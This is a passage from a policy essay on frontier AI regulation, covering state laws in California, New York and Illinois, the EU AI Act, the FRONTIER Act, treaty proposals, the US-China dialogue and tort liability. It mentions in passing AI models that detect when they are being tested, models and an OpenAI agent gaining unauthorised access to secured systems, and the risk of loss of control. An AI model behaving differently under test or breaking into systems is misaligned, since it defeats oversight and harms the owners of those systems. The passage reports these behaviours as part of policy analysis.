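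New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out stricter than California's law but ended up close to it. New York governors can sign a bill on condition that the legislature later passes agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. According to the accounting firm KPMG's comparison of the three laws, negotiators designed the RAISE Act's amendments to match many of California's provisions. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the legislature removed a requirement for independent audits after months of negotiation and heavy industry lobbying. New York kept its shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It also set up its own oversight office and allows larger fines for repeat violations.

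Illinois brought back audits when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The auditors will check each year whether a company has complied with its own framework. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, the technology lobby fought hard against the bill, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not join in. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law takes effect in January 2027 and its framework and audit duties begin a year later. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 if it may pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical harm, according to Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state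 baseline for frontier model oversight*.

Despite these differences, MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds that the three laws have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement mechanisms. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) says the laws look deliberately coordinated, with each state adding a piece. OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a de facto national standard and calls the process "reverse federalism".

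### The EU's duties for model developers

The EU's AI Act relies less on public disclosure and more on disclosure to the regulator. Article 53 applies to developers of all general-purpose models, including many that are far from the frontier. These developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-weight models without systemic risk are exempt from the first two duties.

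Article 55 adds four duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against attack. Separately, developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will.

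These duties are broad and leave unclear how much testing is enough. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out more detailed requirements for companies that choose to sign it. Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the Commission a report on the model's risks and why they are acceptable. It must consider at least four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. It must not go ahead if it finds the risks unacceptable. The company makes that judgement itself, but the Commission can question it.

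| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Almost the same as California | Almost the same as California | Models with systemic risk (presumed above 10^25 operations), whatever the developer's revenue |
| Safety framework | Public | Public | Public, from 2028 | Goes to the Commission; a summary is public only where needed to deal with the risk |
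| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 for imminent danger | Under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Outside check | No audit; the company describes its use of outside assessors | No audit | Annual audit from 2028 | Under the Code, independent evaluation in most cases |
| Duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the main ones in 2028 | August 2025 |

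The European approach is better for sensitive details, such as exactly which biological tasks a model can do, because a company can give them to officials without publishing them. Public frameworks let journalists, rival companies and academics find faults that an overworked official might miss. A law could require companies to give officials a full version and publish a redacted one.

### Approval before release

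Under all these laws, a developer may release its model unless somebody intervenes. Under a licensing system, the developer would need a regulator's approval before release. It would submit its test results and details of its safeguards, and the regulator or its chosen testers would examine the model. The United States approves new medicines in this way.

The choice between a disclosure law and a licensing law matters most when it is unclear whether a model is dangerous. Under a disclosure law, the company can start selling the model, and an official who is worried about it has to assemble a case quickly. Under a licensing law, the company cannot sell the model until the regulator approves it, so the company has a strong commercial reason to produce better evidence.

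But a regulator needs some basis for approving a model. A drug company tests its product on a defined disease, and the regulator can compare patients who took it with those who did not. A general-purpose model has no defined set of uses, and some models can now detect when they are being tested. A nervous official might refuse models that would have helped hospitals fix their software, while a confident one might wrongly certify a dangerous model as safe. Approval at release would also have come too late to stop the attacks that took place during testing, so a licence meant to prevent such attacks would have to cover training as well.

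Other proposals borrow parts of licensing. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) want Congress to create an expert agency that enforces rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection. They accept that laws for a few frontier companies may be necessary, but consider them "wholly incomplete" because those companies also depend on data and cloud markets that Congress never properly regulated. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella praised the idea. An industry body could hire experts more easily than a government department, but it would rely on the companies it was judging.

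The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further. It would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public, and ban the release of superintelligence altogether. According to Crowell & Moring, its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research and to gain access to secured systems without authorisation. Existing models have already gained such access, so the bill's scope would depend heavily on how many of the criteria a model had to meet.

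### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, falls between disclosure and licensing. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It began as one part of their broader June draft, the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developers, each with the duties of the tiers below it. Any developer above 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. These incidents include loss of control, and the summary does not include California's condition that someone must be hurt. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also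 need a public framework and an annual audit of whether it complied. A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

An auditor would check whether the company had kept its promises. A verification organisation would go well beyond the Illinois law by also judging whether those promises were good enough, with access to unredacted records at any time.

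The bill requires a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, a standard that could be rather permissive. A one-in-a-hundred chance of a $10 billion disaster has an expected cost of $100 million, and a popular model might easily bring benefits worth more than that. Those benefits might not go to the people harmed by the disaster. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation do not usually let an operator justify a serious danger to bystanders by the usefulness of its product.

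If a verification organisation decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after making a fresh finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful defiance would be a crime.

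These procedures are much clearer than the improvised use of export controls against Anthropic in June. The bill would also make such orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This might not have prevented the June episode, since an administration could cite national security or trade as its reason instead.

The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending by rule, but the summary includes no power to lower them. A regulator might need to lower them as companies learn to produce dangerous abilities with less computing power.

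### The dispute over preemption

The sponsors aimed the bill's original preemption clause at the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. States would have kept their general laws, their rules for people who deploy or use AI, and their protections for children.

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Juan Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a federal framework must be "a unifying, preemptive statute" because a patchwork of state rules is costly and self-defeating. The chief economist of the CCIA, a technology trade group, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that, on the CCIA's own assumptions, about $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption.

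That estimate concerns state AI laws in general and is a poor guide to the cost of three frontier laws that closely resemble each other. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed that New York's legislators harmonised the RAISE Act with SB 53 instead of adding to a patchwork. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave conflicting laws on age verification as his example of the problem at a debate in December 2026. A developer can satisfy all three frontier laws by following the strictest version of each duty. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that a new voluntary governance framework is designed to do roughly this. Industry would have a stronger case if another ten states wrote their own definitions.

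State officials and safety groups mainly fear that Congress will pass one modest law and then do nothing for years. The June draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that this would turn the current floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling", as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, said in the December debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Yet Fiefia thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and would leave matters like deepfakes and children's safety to the states.

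The two sides are closer on frontier models than on AI law in general. A single federal rule makes good sense for a risk that no state can keep within its borders, if the rule is at least as strong as what it replaces and Congress or an agency can tighten it quickly. The original FRONTIER Act was stronger than the state laws on verification and emergency powers but less adaptable, because a state that wanted to respond to a new danger from frontier developers would have had to wait for the federal government to act.

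The federal executive has tried to restrain the states without a statute. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would displace conflicting state ones. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that neither the President nor the Commission has the authority to displace state laws. Political pressure has worked better. In February 2026 the White House called Fiefia's frontier bill "unfixable" in a message to a leader of Utah's Senate, and the bill died there after clearing a House committee without dissent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

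On 19 November Trahan released an outline of the revised bill, which turns the preemption clause into a floor. According to a Politico report relayed by Lau and colleagues, the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. A floor could cause a good deal of litigation, because someone would have to decide, for example, whether a state law with faster incident reports but no verification is more protective than a federal law with slower reports and strict verification.

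The midterm elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They can probably pass a bill through the House without Obernolte, but most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate. The President could also veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so with every member voting, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects that the need to survive a veto will push Congress towards light rules.

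A federal law that lets states set stricter rules is harder to pass, because the White House and much of the industry mainly wanted a single national standard. Restoring the ban on stricter state rules might win Trump's signature but lose many Democrats' support. Another serious incident could change these positions, but for now a binding federal law in 2027 looks possible rather than likely.

### Laws built on companies' own promises

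The state laws leave companies to write most of the rules they must follow. If a company's framework has gaps, the law has the same gaps, and an auditor who checks compliance with that framework will find nothing wrong.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, measured how large the gaps were. Working at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management, they scored twelve companies' frameworks on each of 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave the quotations and reasoning behind each score.

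Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion would score 54%.

| Area | Median | Best practice of all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, and who checks them | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: precautions and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
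| Identification: finding the risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: measuring risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

The percentages depend on the yardstick, which comes from an earlier proposal by some of the same researchers. A company that weighted the criteria differently would arrive at a different score. The researchers also point out that the scoring involved judgement and that they scored what companies had written down, which may differ from what the companies do. An 18% score therefore does not mean that a company takes only 18% of the necessary precautions. The comparison with the combined best practice is more robust, because it shows that companies had left out commitments that their competitors considered feasible.

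The specific omissions are more worrying than the average scores. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. On loss of control, companies tended to describe open research questions instead of precautions. Most also used phrases like "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development.

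Such wording makes enforcement difficult. A company that has promised to consider a pause can consider it briefly, carry on, and truthfully tell an auditor that it complied, while one that has promised to stop at a defined threshold breaks the law if it doesn't. Under the state laws, the companies with the most specific commitments therefore take on the most legal risk, which gives their lawyers a reason to make frameworks vaguer. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains legally unclear what would count as violating a framework under SB 53.

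Defenders of these laws can reply that legislators will learn what to require through disclosure. The scoring study's comparison of twelve companies was possible only because their frameworks were public, and a legislature could turn its list of omissions into a list of mandatory contents. The FRONTIER Act would partly do this by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements within 180 days, and the EU's Code already specifies much of what a framework should contain. Rules have also become stricter in one respect, as Illinois added audits within a year of SB 53's passage.

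This reply works better for incident reports than for frameworks. Officials learn something new from a report of a break-in, however vague the company's earlier promises were, but they learn mainly from a heavily qualified framework that the company wanted to keep its options open. SB 53 at least requires a company to publish its reasons when it materially changes its framework, which answers one complaint in the study, that outsiders could not tell a sensible revision from a weakened commitment. But California had no power to hold Anthropic to its promise to pause when the company dropped it in February 2026, even though the law was already in force.

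## The view that national law cannot suffice without international agreement

Even a strict American law may not bind frontier developers' foreign rivals. Some researchers, AI executives and politicians therefore think that no country can deal with the most serious risks through its own law alone. Most of them also want national laws.

### Shared risk and competition

Harm from a frontier model often falls outside the country that regulates its developer. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia has said an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Yet Australians have no vote on how American companies test their models. Congress hears about the full cost of stricter rules to American companies, while part of the benefit would go to foreigners.

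Competition makes this worse. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins" and his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. A government that believes this will see a year's delay as a danger in itself. Companies face the same pressure from each other. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does best by pressing on whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone held back.

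A single careless developer may also be enough to cause a catastrophe, for example if its model helps someone make a contagious pathogen. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each have a 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 9.6%. A law that covers three of them and removes nine-tenths of their risk brings the total down to about 4.5%. The law more than halves the risk, but most of what remains comes from the two developers it does not cover, so making it stricter would hardly help.

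### A two-country example

In a simple model, two countries must each choose strict or lax rules. A country that chooses lax rules gains 10, through faster growth or military advantage, but the added risk harms both countries by 8 each. If both are strict, both get 0. If only one is lax, it gets 10 − 8 = 2 and the other gets −8. If both are lax, each gets 10 − 8 − 8 = −6.

Each country gains 2 by choosing lax rules, whatever the other does. Both therefore choose lax rules and end up with −6 each. If both kept an agreement to adopt strict rules, each would get 0 instead.

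If the shared cost rises to 12, a country that chooses lax rules gains 10 and loses 12, so strict rules are its best choice even if its neighbour is lax. Neither country then needs a treaty. The argument therefore depends on how much of the harm a country expects to bear itself. With a gain of 10, the dilemma exists only when the cost to each country is between 5 and 10. Below 5, both countries are better off when both are lax than when both are strict.

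| Choices | Each lax country costs everyone 8 | Each lax country costs everyone 12 | A single disaster costs everyone 12 if anyone is lax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both strict | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| One lax, one strict | 2 and −8 | −2 and −12 | −2 and −12 |
| Both lax | −6 and −6 | −14 and −14 | −2 and −2 |

Adding up the harm from each country's lax rules makes sense for cyberattacks, since more careless developers will probably cause more break-ins, but it makes less sense for a catastrophe that can happen only once. A country that expects its neighbour to be lax expects to suffer the disaster anyway, so it may as well take the gain from lax rules. It will choose strict rules only if it trusts the neighbour to do the same. This is a better argument for a treaty than the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, because it holds even when every government takes the danger seriously. It also means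 that a treaty's inspections could matter more than its penalties.

Governments act on the harm they expect, which may differ from the real harm. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk. In one scenario, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. According to the newspaper, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to believe that a catastrophe would harm it more, rather than when it has fewer chips. If that is right, showing a rival government what went wrong in one's own laboratories could help as much as restricting its supply of chips.

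### What the treaty proposals would require

The idea of a treaty predates the incidents of 2026. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew on the treaties against nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has written a more detailed draft. MIRI is a nonprofit that considers human extinction a plausible result of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task.

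Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

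The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The ban would start at a tenth of the EU's compute threshold and a hundredth of the usual American one. They estimate that DeepSeek's R1, which was publicly available by early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the treaty would forbid training another model on that scale.

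The coalition can verify the limit by monitoring chips, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised ones. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips and check what the chips were being used for.

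The treaty would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Research is harder to police than data centres because a few people with a good idea are much easier to hide, and inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the treaty's drawbacks, which include lost benefits from AI, the end of the American lead and possible leaks of secrets through inspections. They also say that the political will for it does not yet exist.

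### Calls to prepare for a slowdown

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a much more cautious statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, in case a slowdown became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they did not propose a way to verify a slowdown but wanted the effort to develop one.

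OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Only about 4% of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it, by one count there, but they include several of the people who direct the research. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement was "softpedaling" because it did not say how likely its signatories considered a disaster, though a blunter text would probably have had fewer signatures.

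In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): outside evaluators working inside each frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The New Indian Express describes four levels within the third step, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

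Amodei relies on the embedded evaluators for verification. They would have roughly the same access as an employee. This could work well where a company invites them in, but it is less clear that the Chinese or US government would let foreigners work inside its country's leading laboratories.

The newspaper doubts that outsiders could verify a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors. It contrasts this with the Cold War limits on missiles, which satellites could count. A data centre training the next model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them. MIRI's inspectors would avoid this problem by checking the chips in person, but governments would have to accept far more intrusion.

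*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, is mostly about American legislation. Amodei still wants coordination with China, provided the United States keeps its export controls, but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead, so international coordination is "likely required".

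Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it would take to make very capable AI safe. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. Assessments cited by Prabhakar and colleagues put the American lead at three to eight months, so the United States could not slow down for that long by itself without losing its lead, unless export controls or security measures made the lead longer. Amodei's figure therefore gives some support to Lifland's conclusion.

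### An international agency

PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), which summarizes an October essay by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr, reports that more than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency. LaForge and Orr want countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to act together, including by requiring testing before release and independent audits as conditions of access to their markets. These countries would also share testing facilities and a common system for reporting incidents, and bring an agreed position to an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. Testing before release would not cover a model that a developer keeps for itself.

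The European Union is pursuing a global pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that EU officials hope Trump's losses in the midterm elections will make agreement easier. Several European groups have also asked EU leaders to support Canada's proposal for a Technology Stability Board. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators but cannot give them orders.

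### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most to these plans, have agreed to talk. On 25 September 2026, at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November. The Chinese statement used almost the same words but called it an "AI Dialogue", according to the texts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

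In November Bessent said the two governments were setting up the channel so that each could promptly warn the other. He also expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Neither government appears to have announced that the November round took place.

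The United States and China have so far promised only to talk and to warn each other, with no limits on what either may build and nothing to verify. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the summit's results might already be close to the most that the relationship would allow, VOA reported. A warning channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power grid, for instance, the Chinese government would want to know whether anyone had ordered the attack.

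### Whether to wait for an agreement

A treaty binds governments, which then need domestic law to bind companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the United States and China could use a channel to warn each other, both would need systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. He thinks one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources without permission. California's law may not cover such a break-in, and its reports go to a state office, so Washington might not receive a warning to pass on. National reporting laws are therefore a first step towards an agreement.

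Agreement may also come too late. Governments signed the test ban eighteen years after the first nuclear explosion. In September Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could take over much of the internet, and the Geneva summit falls within that period. National laws can be slow too, but California enacted SB 53 about a year after the veto of its first bill.

A country can act alone without giving up on agreement. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a pause in which one company stops its research on new capabilities, moves the staff to safety and product work, and resumes if nobody follows. A country could try the same. In the two-country example with a cost of 8, a country that is strict alone for a year gets −8 instead of −6, a loss of 2. It gains 6 in each later year that both are strict. The attempt is therefore worthwhile if it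 has more than a one-in-three chance of leading to one year of joint restraint, or a smaller chance of leading to a longer agreement. This calculation leaves out any lasting loss of position during the first year, which is what American officials fear most.

A shared body could also entrench the lead of whoever is ahead when it begins. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow, and objects to letting the industry police itself. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). MIRI's draft would give China an equal place, but its governing council would start with only two members, the United States and China, so countries such as India or Brazil would have to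 accept limits those two had set.

The concern about entrenchment is a reason to design such a body carefully, but some of the groundwork can start before anyone has agreed on its members. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends that the United States speed up work on technology that would let distrustful governments check each other's compliance, and avoid regulation that concentrates power in a few companies. It also recommends extending the American lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations, though this is unlikely to ease the concerns expressed in the *Global Times*.

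## Whether courts can make developers pay for large-scale harm

The view that existing law is enough depends heavily on lawsuits, both to compensate victims and to make developers careful. Most of these suits fall under tort law, which in the United States consists mainly of judges' decisions and differs from state to state. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) give tort law an important but subsidiary role, and would probably prefer regulation by an agency to lawsuits if they had to choose one. Following one claim from start to finish shows why.

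### A negligence claim after an attack on hospitals

Suppose a criminal with modest computer skills uses a general-purpose model to write a program that shuts down a network of twelve hospitals for three weeks. Ambulances have to drive further, and some patients die. The network loses $200 million in income. The criminal has no money, so the victims sue the model's developer for negligence. They have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached this duty, that the breach caused their loss, and that the law compensates losses of this type.

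The victims have a good argument that the developer owed them a duty of care. Everyone must take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, and a company owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who never bought anything from it. The developer will reply that the law rarely makes one person responsible for controlling another. OpenAI made a similar argument in federal court about the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, whose accused gunman had conversations with ChatGPT. The company said it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

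To decide whether the developer breached its duty, a court asks what a reasonably careful company would have done. American judges sometimes use a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. A defendant is negligent if it left out a precaution for which

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would have prevented and L is the size of that harm. If a better filter cost $3 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $500 million hospital attack by one percentage point, it would save $5 million in expected harm. A developer that did without it would be negligent.

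Nobody has a reliable figure for P, the probability of harm, so courts rely on other evidence. They treat a breach of a safety statute or of usual industry standards as a strong sign of negligence. The new state laws could therefore help victims, even though the fines go to the government. But industry standards are a poor test of negligence if most companies' safety frameworks are vague.

Sometimes the event itself is evidence of fault. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the legal scholar Anat Lior gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. A court can infer that something was wrong with the car without examining its software. This reasoning would work for an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers unprompted, but less well for a model that wrote a program at a user's request, since people buy it to write programs.

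Negligence law can also discourage companies from looking for dangers in their models. A developer that tests its model thoroughly creates documents that victims can later use to prove the company knew of the risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require such tests, or make them count as evidence of care.

Causation is harder for the victims. They must show that, more probably than not, the attack would have failed without the developer's carelessness. Suppose such a criminal succeeds with probability p₀ using ordinary tools and p₁ with the help of the badly protected model. If the model never spoils an attack that would otherwise have worked, the chance that it made the difference in a successful attack is

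(p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

The victims win on this point only if the model more than doubled the attacker's chance of success. If it raised that chance from 10% to 50%, the probability that the attack succeeded because of the model is 80%, which is enough, but a rise from 30% to 50% gives only 40%. A model that gives moderate help to thousands of fairly competent criminals could do enormous damage, and its developer might never have to pay for any of it.

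The victims also need to know which model the criminal used. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if a thief uses AI to get someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. The developer of a hosted model may have the criminal's conversations on its servers, and a court can order it to hand them over. If the criminal ran an open-weight model on his own computer, there may be no such record. In either case, the developer can argue that the criminal would have got the same help from a competitor's model.

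Even if the harm would not have happened without the model, a court may hold only the criminal liable. Courts increasingly excuse a defendant from liability for someone else's misuse only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. Developers have warned so often about AI-assisted cyberattacks that they would struggle to call one unforeseeable. But van der Merwe and colleagues describe foreseeability as a "nebulous and pliable" concept, which judges sometimes use to avoid a result they think unfair. Some courts have protected gun makers from claims over quite predictable crimes. Approaches vary widely between states, so whether a hospital network wins its case might depend on where it sues.

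The last obstacle is that negligence law usually does not compensate purely economic loss, meaning lost money that does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to their property. California's Supreme Court applied this rule in 2019 to a gas leak near Los Angeles that had driven thousands of residents from their homes. Local businesses that lost customers could not recover the lost income from the gas company.

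The families of the dead patients would not have this problem. The hospitals might avoid it if the program ruined equipment or, in some courts, data. A laboratory that lost three weeks of orders from the hospitals would probably get nothing. Judges use the rule to limit liability, so it is a serious obstacle after a cyberattack, when much of the loss comes from business interruptions that spread from one company to the next.

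### Whether a model is a product

Victims who cannot prove carelessness might try product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. In practice, product liability mixes strict liability with negligence, and some states' rules are close to negligence, though lawyers often call it strict. In the hospital case, the victims would probably claim a design defect, arguing that the developer could reasonably have built a safer model.

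A court would first have to accept that a model is a product. A 2024 review by van der Merwe and colleagues of the few decisions on software suggests that courts most often don't treat it as a product unless it is part of a physical object. A 1991 case shows a sensible reason for this reluctance. A federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had become gravely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of wild mushrooms, because it did not want to make publishers strictly liable for ideas. The court accepted, however, that a pilot's navigation chart could be a product, since it works more like a compass than a book. A chatbot's advice about mushrooms resembles the encyclopedia, but an agent that writes a program and runs it on somebody's computer seems much closer to the compass.

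In October 2026, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is not a product when it asked the Florida court to dismiss three suits over the university shooting, according to *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026). Congress could settle the question. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would define AI systems as products.

Victims would then have to show that a safer design was possible. A suit over the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, suggests one way to do this. Her parents allege that ChatGPT gave her a 25-day schedule for stopping her medication. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains that their lawyers rely on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models. Users could not override the rulebook's ban on reproducing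 copyrighted text, but its guidance on medical advice had less authority. The lawyers conclude that OpenAI knew how to build the protection Wan needed.

The hospitals could likewise argue that a developer that blocks help with biological weapons could also have blocked help with attack software. Hospitals' own security staff ask models for the same kind of help when they look for weaknesses, which weakens this argument. A court would have to weigh the attacks that a stricter model would prevent against the security repairs it would hinder. Under product liability, the victims would still face disputes over causation, the criminal's role and lost income.

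### What courts have decided so far

Courts have decided very little about general-purpose models. The best-known ruling is in Garcia v. Character Technologies, a suit against the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI and against Google. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, had become intensely attached to one of the service's chatbots before he took his own life in February 2024, aged 14. Garcia's claims included negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025).

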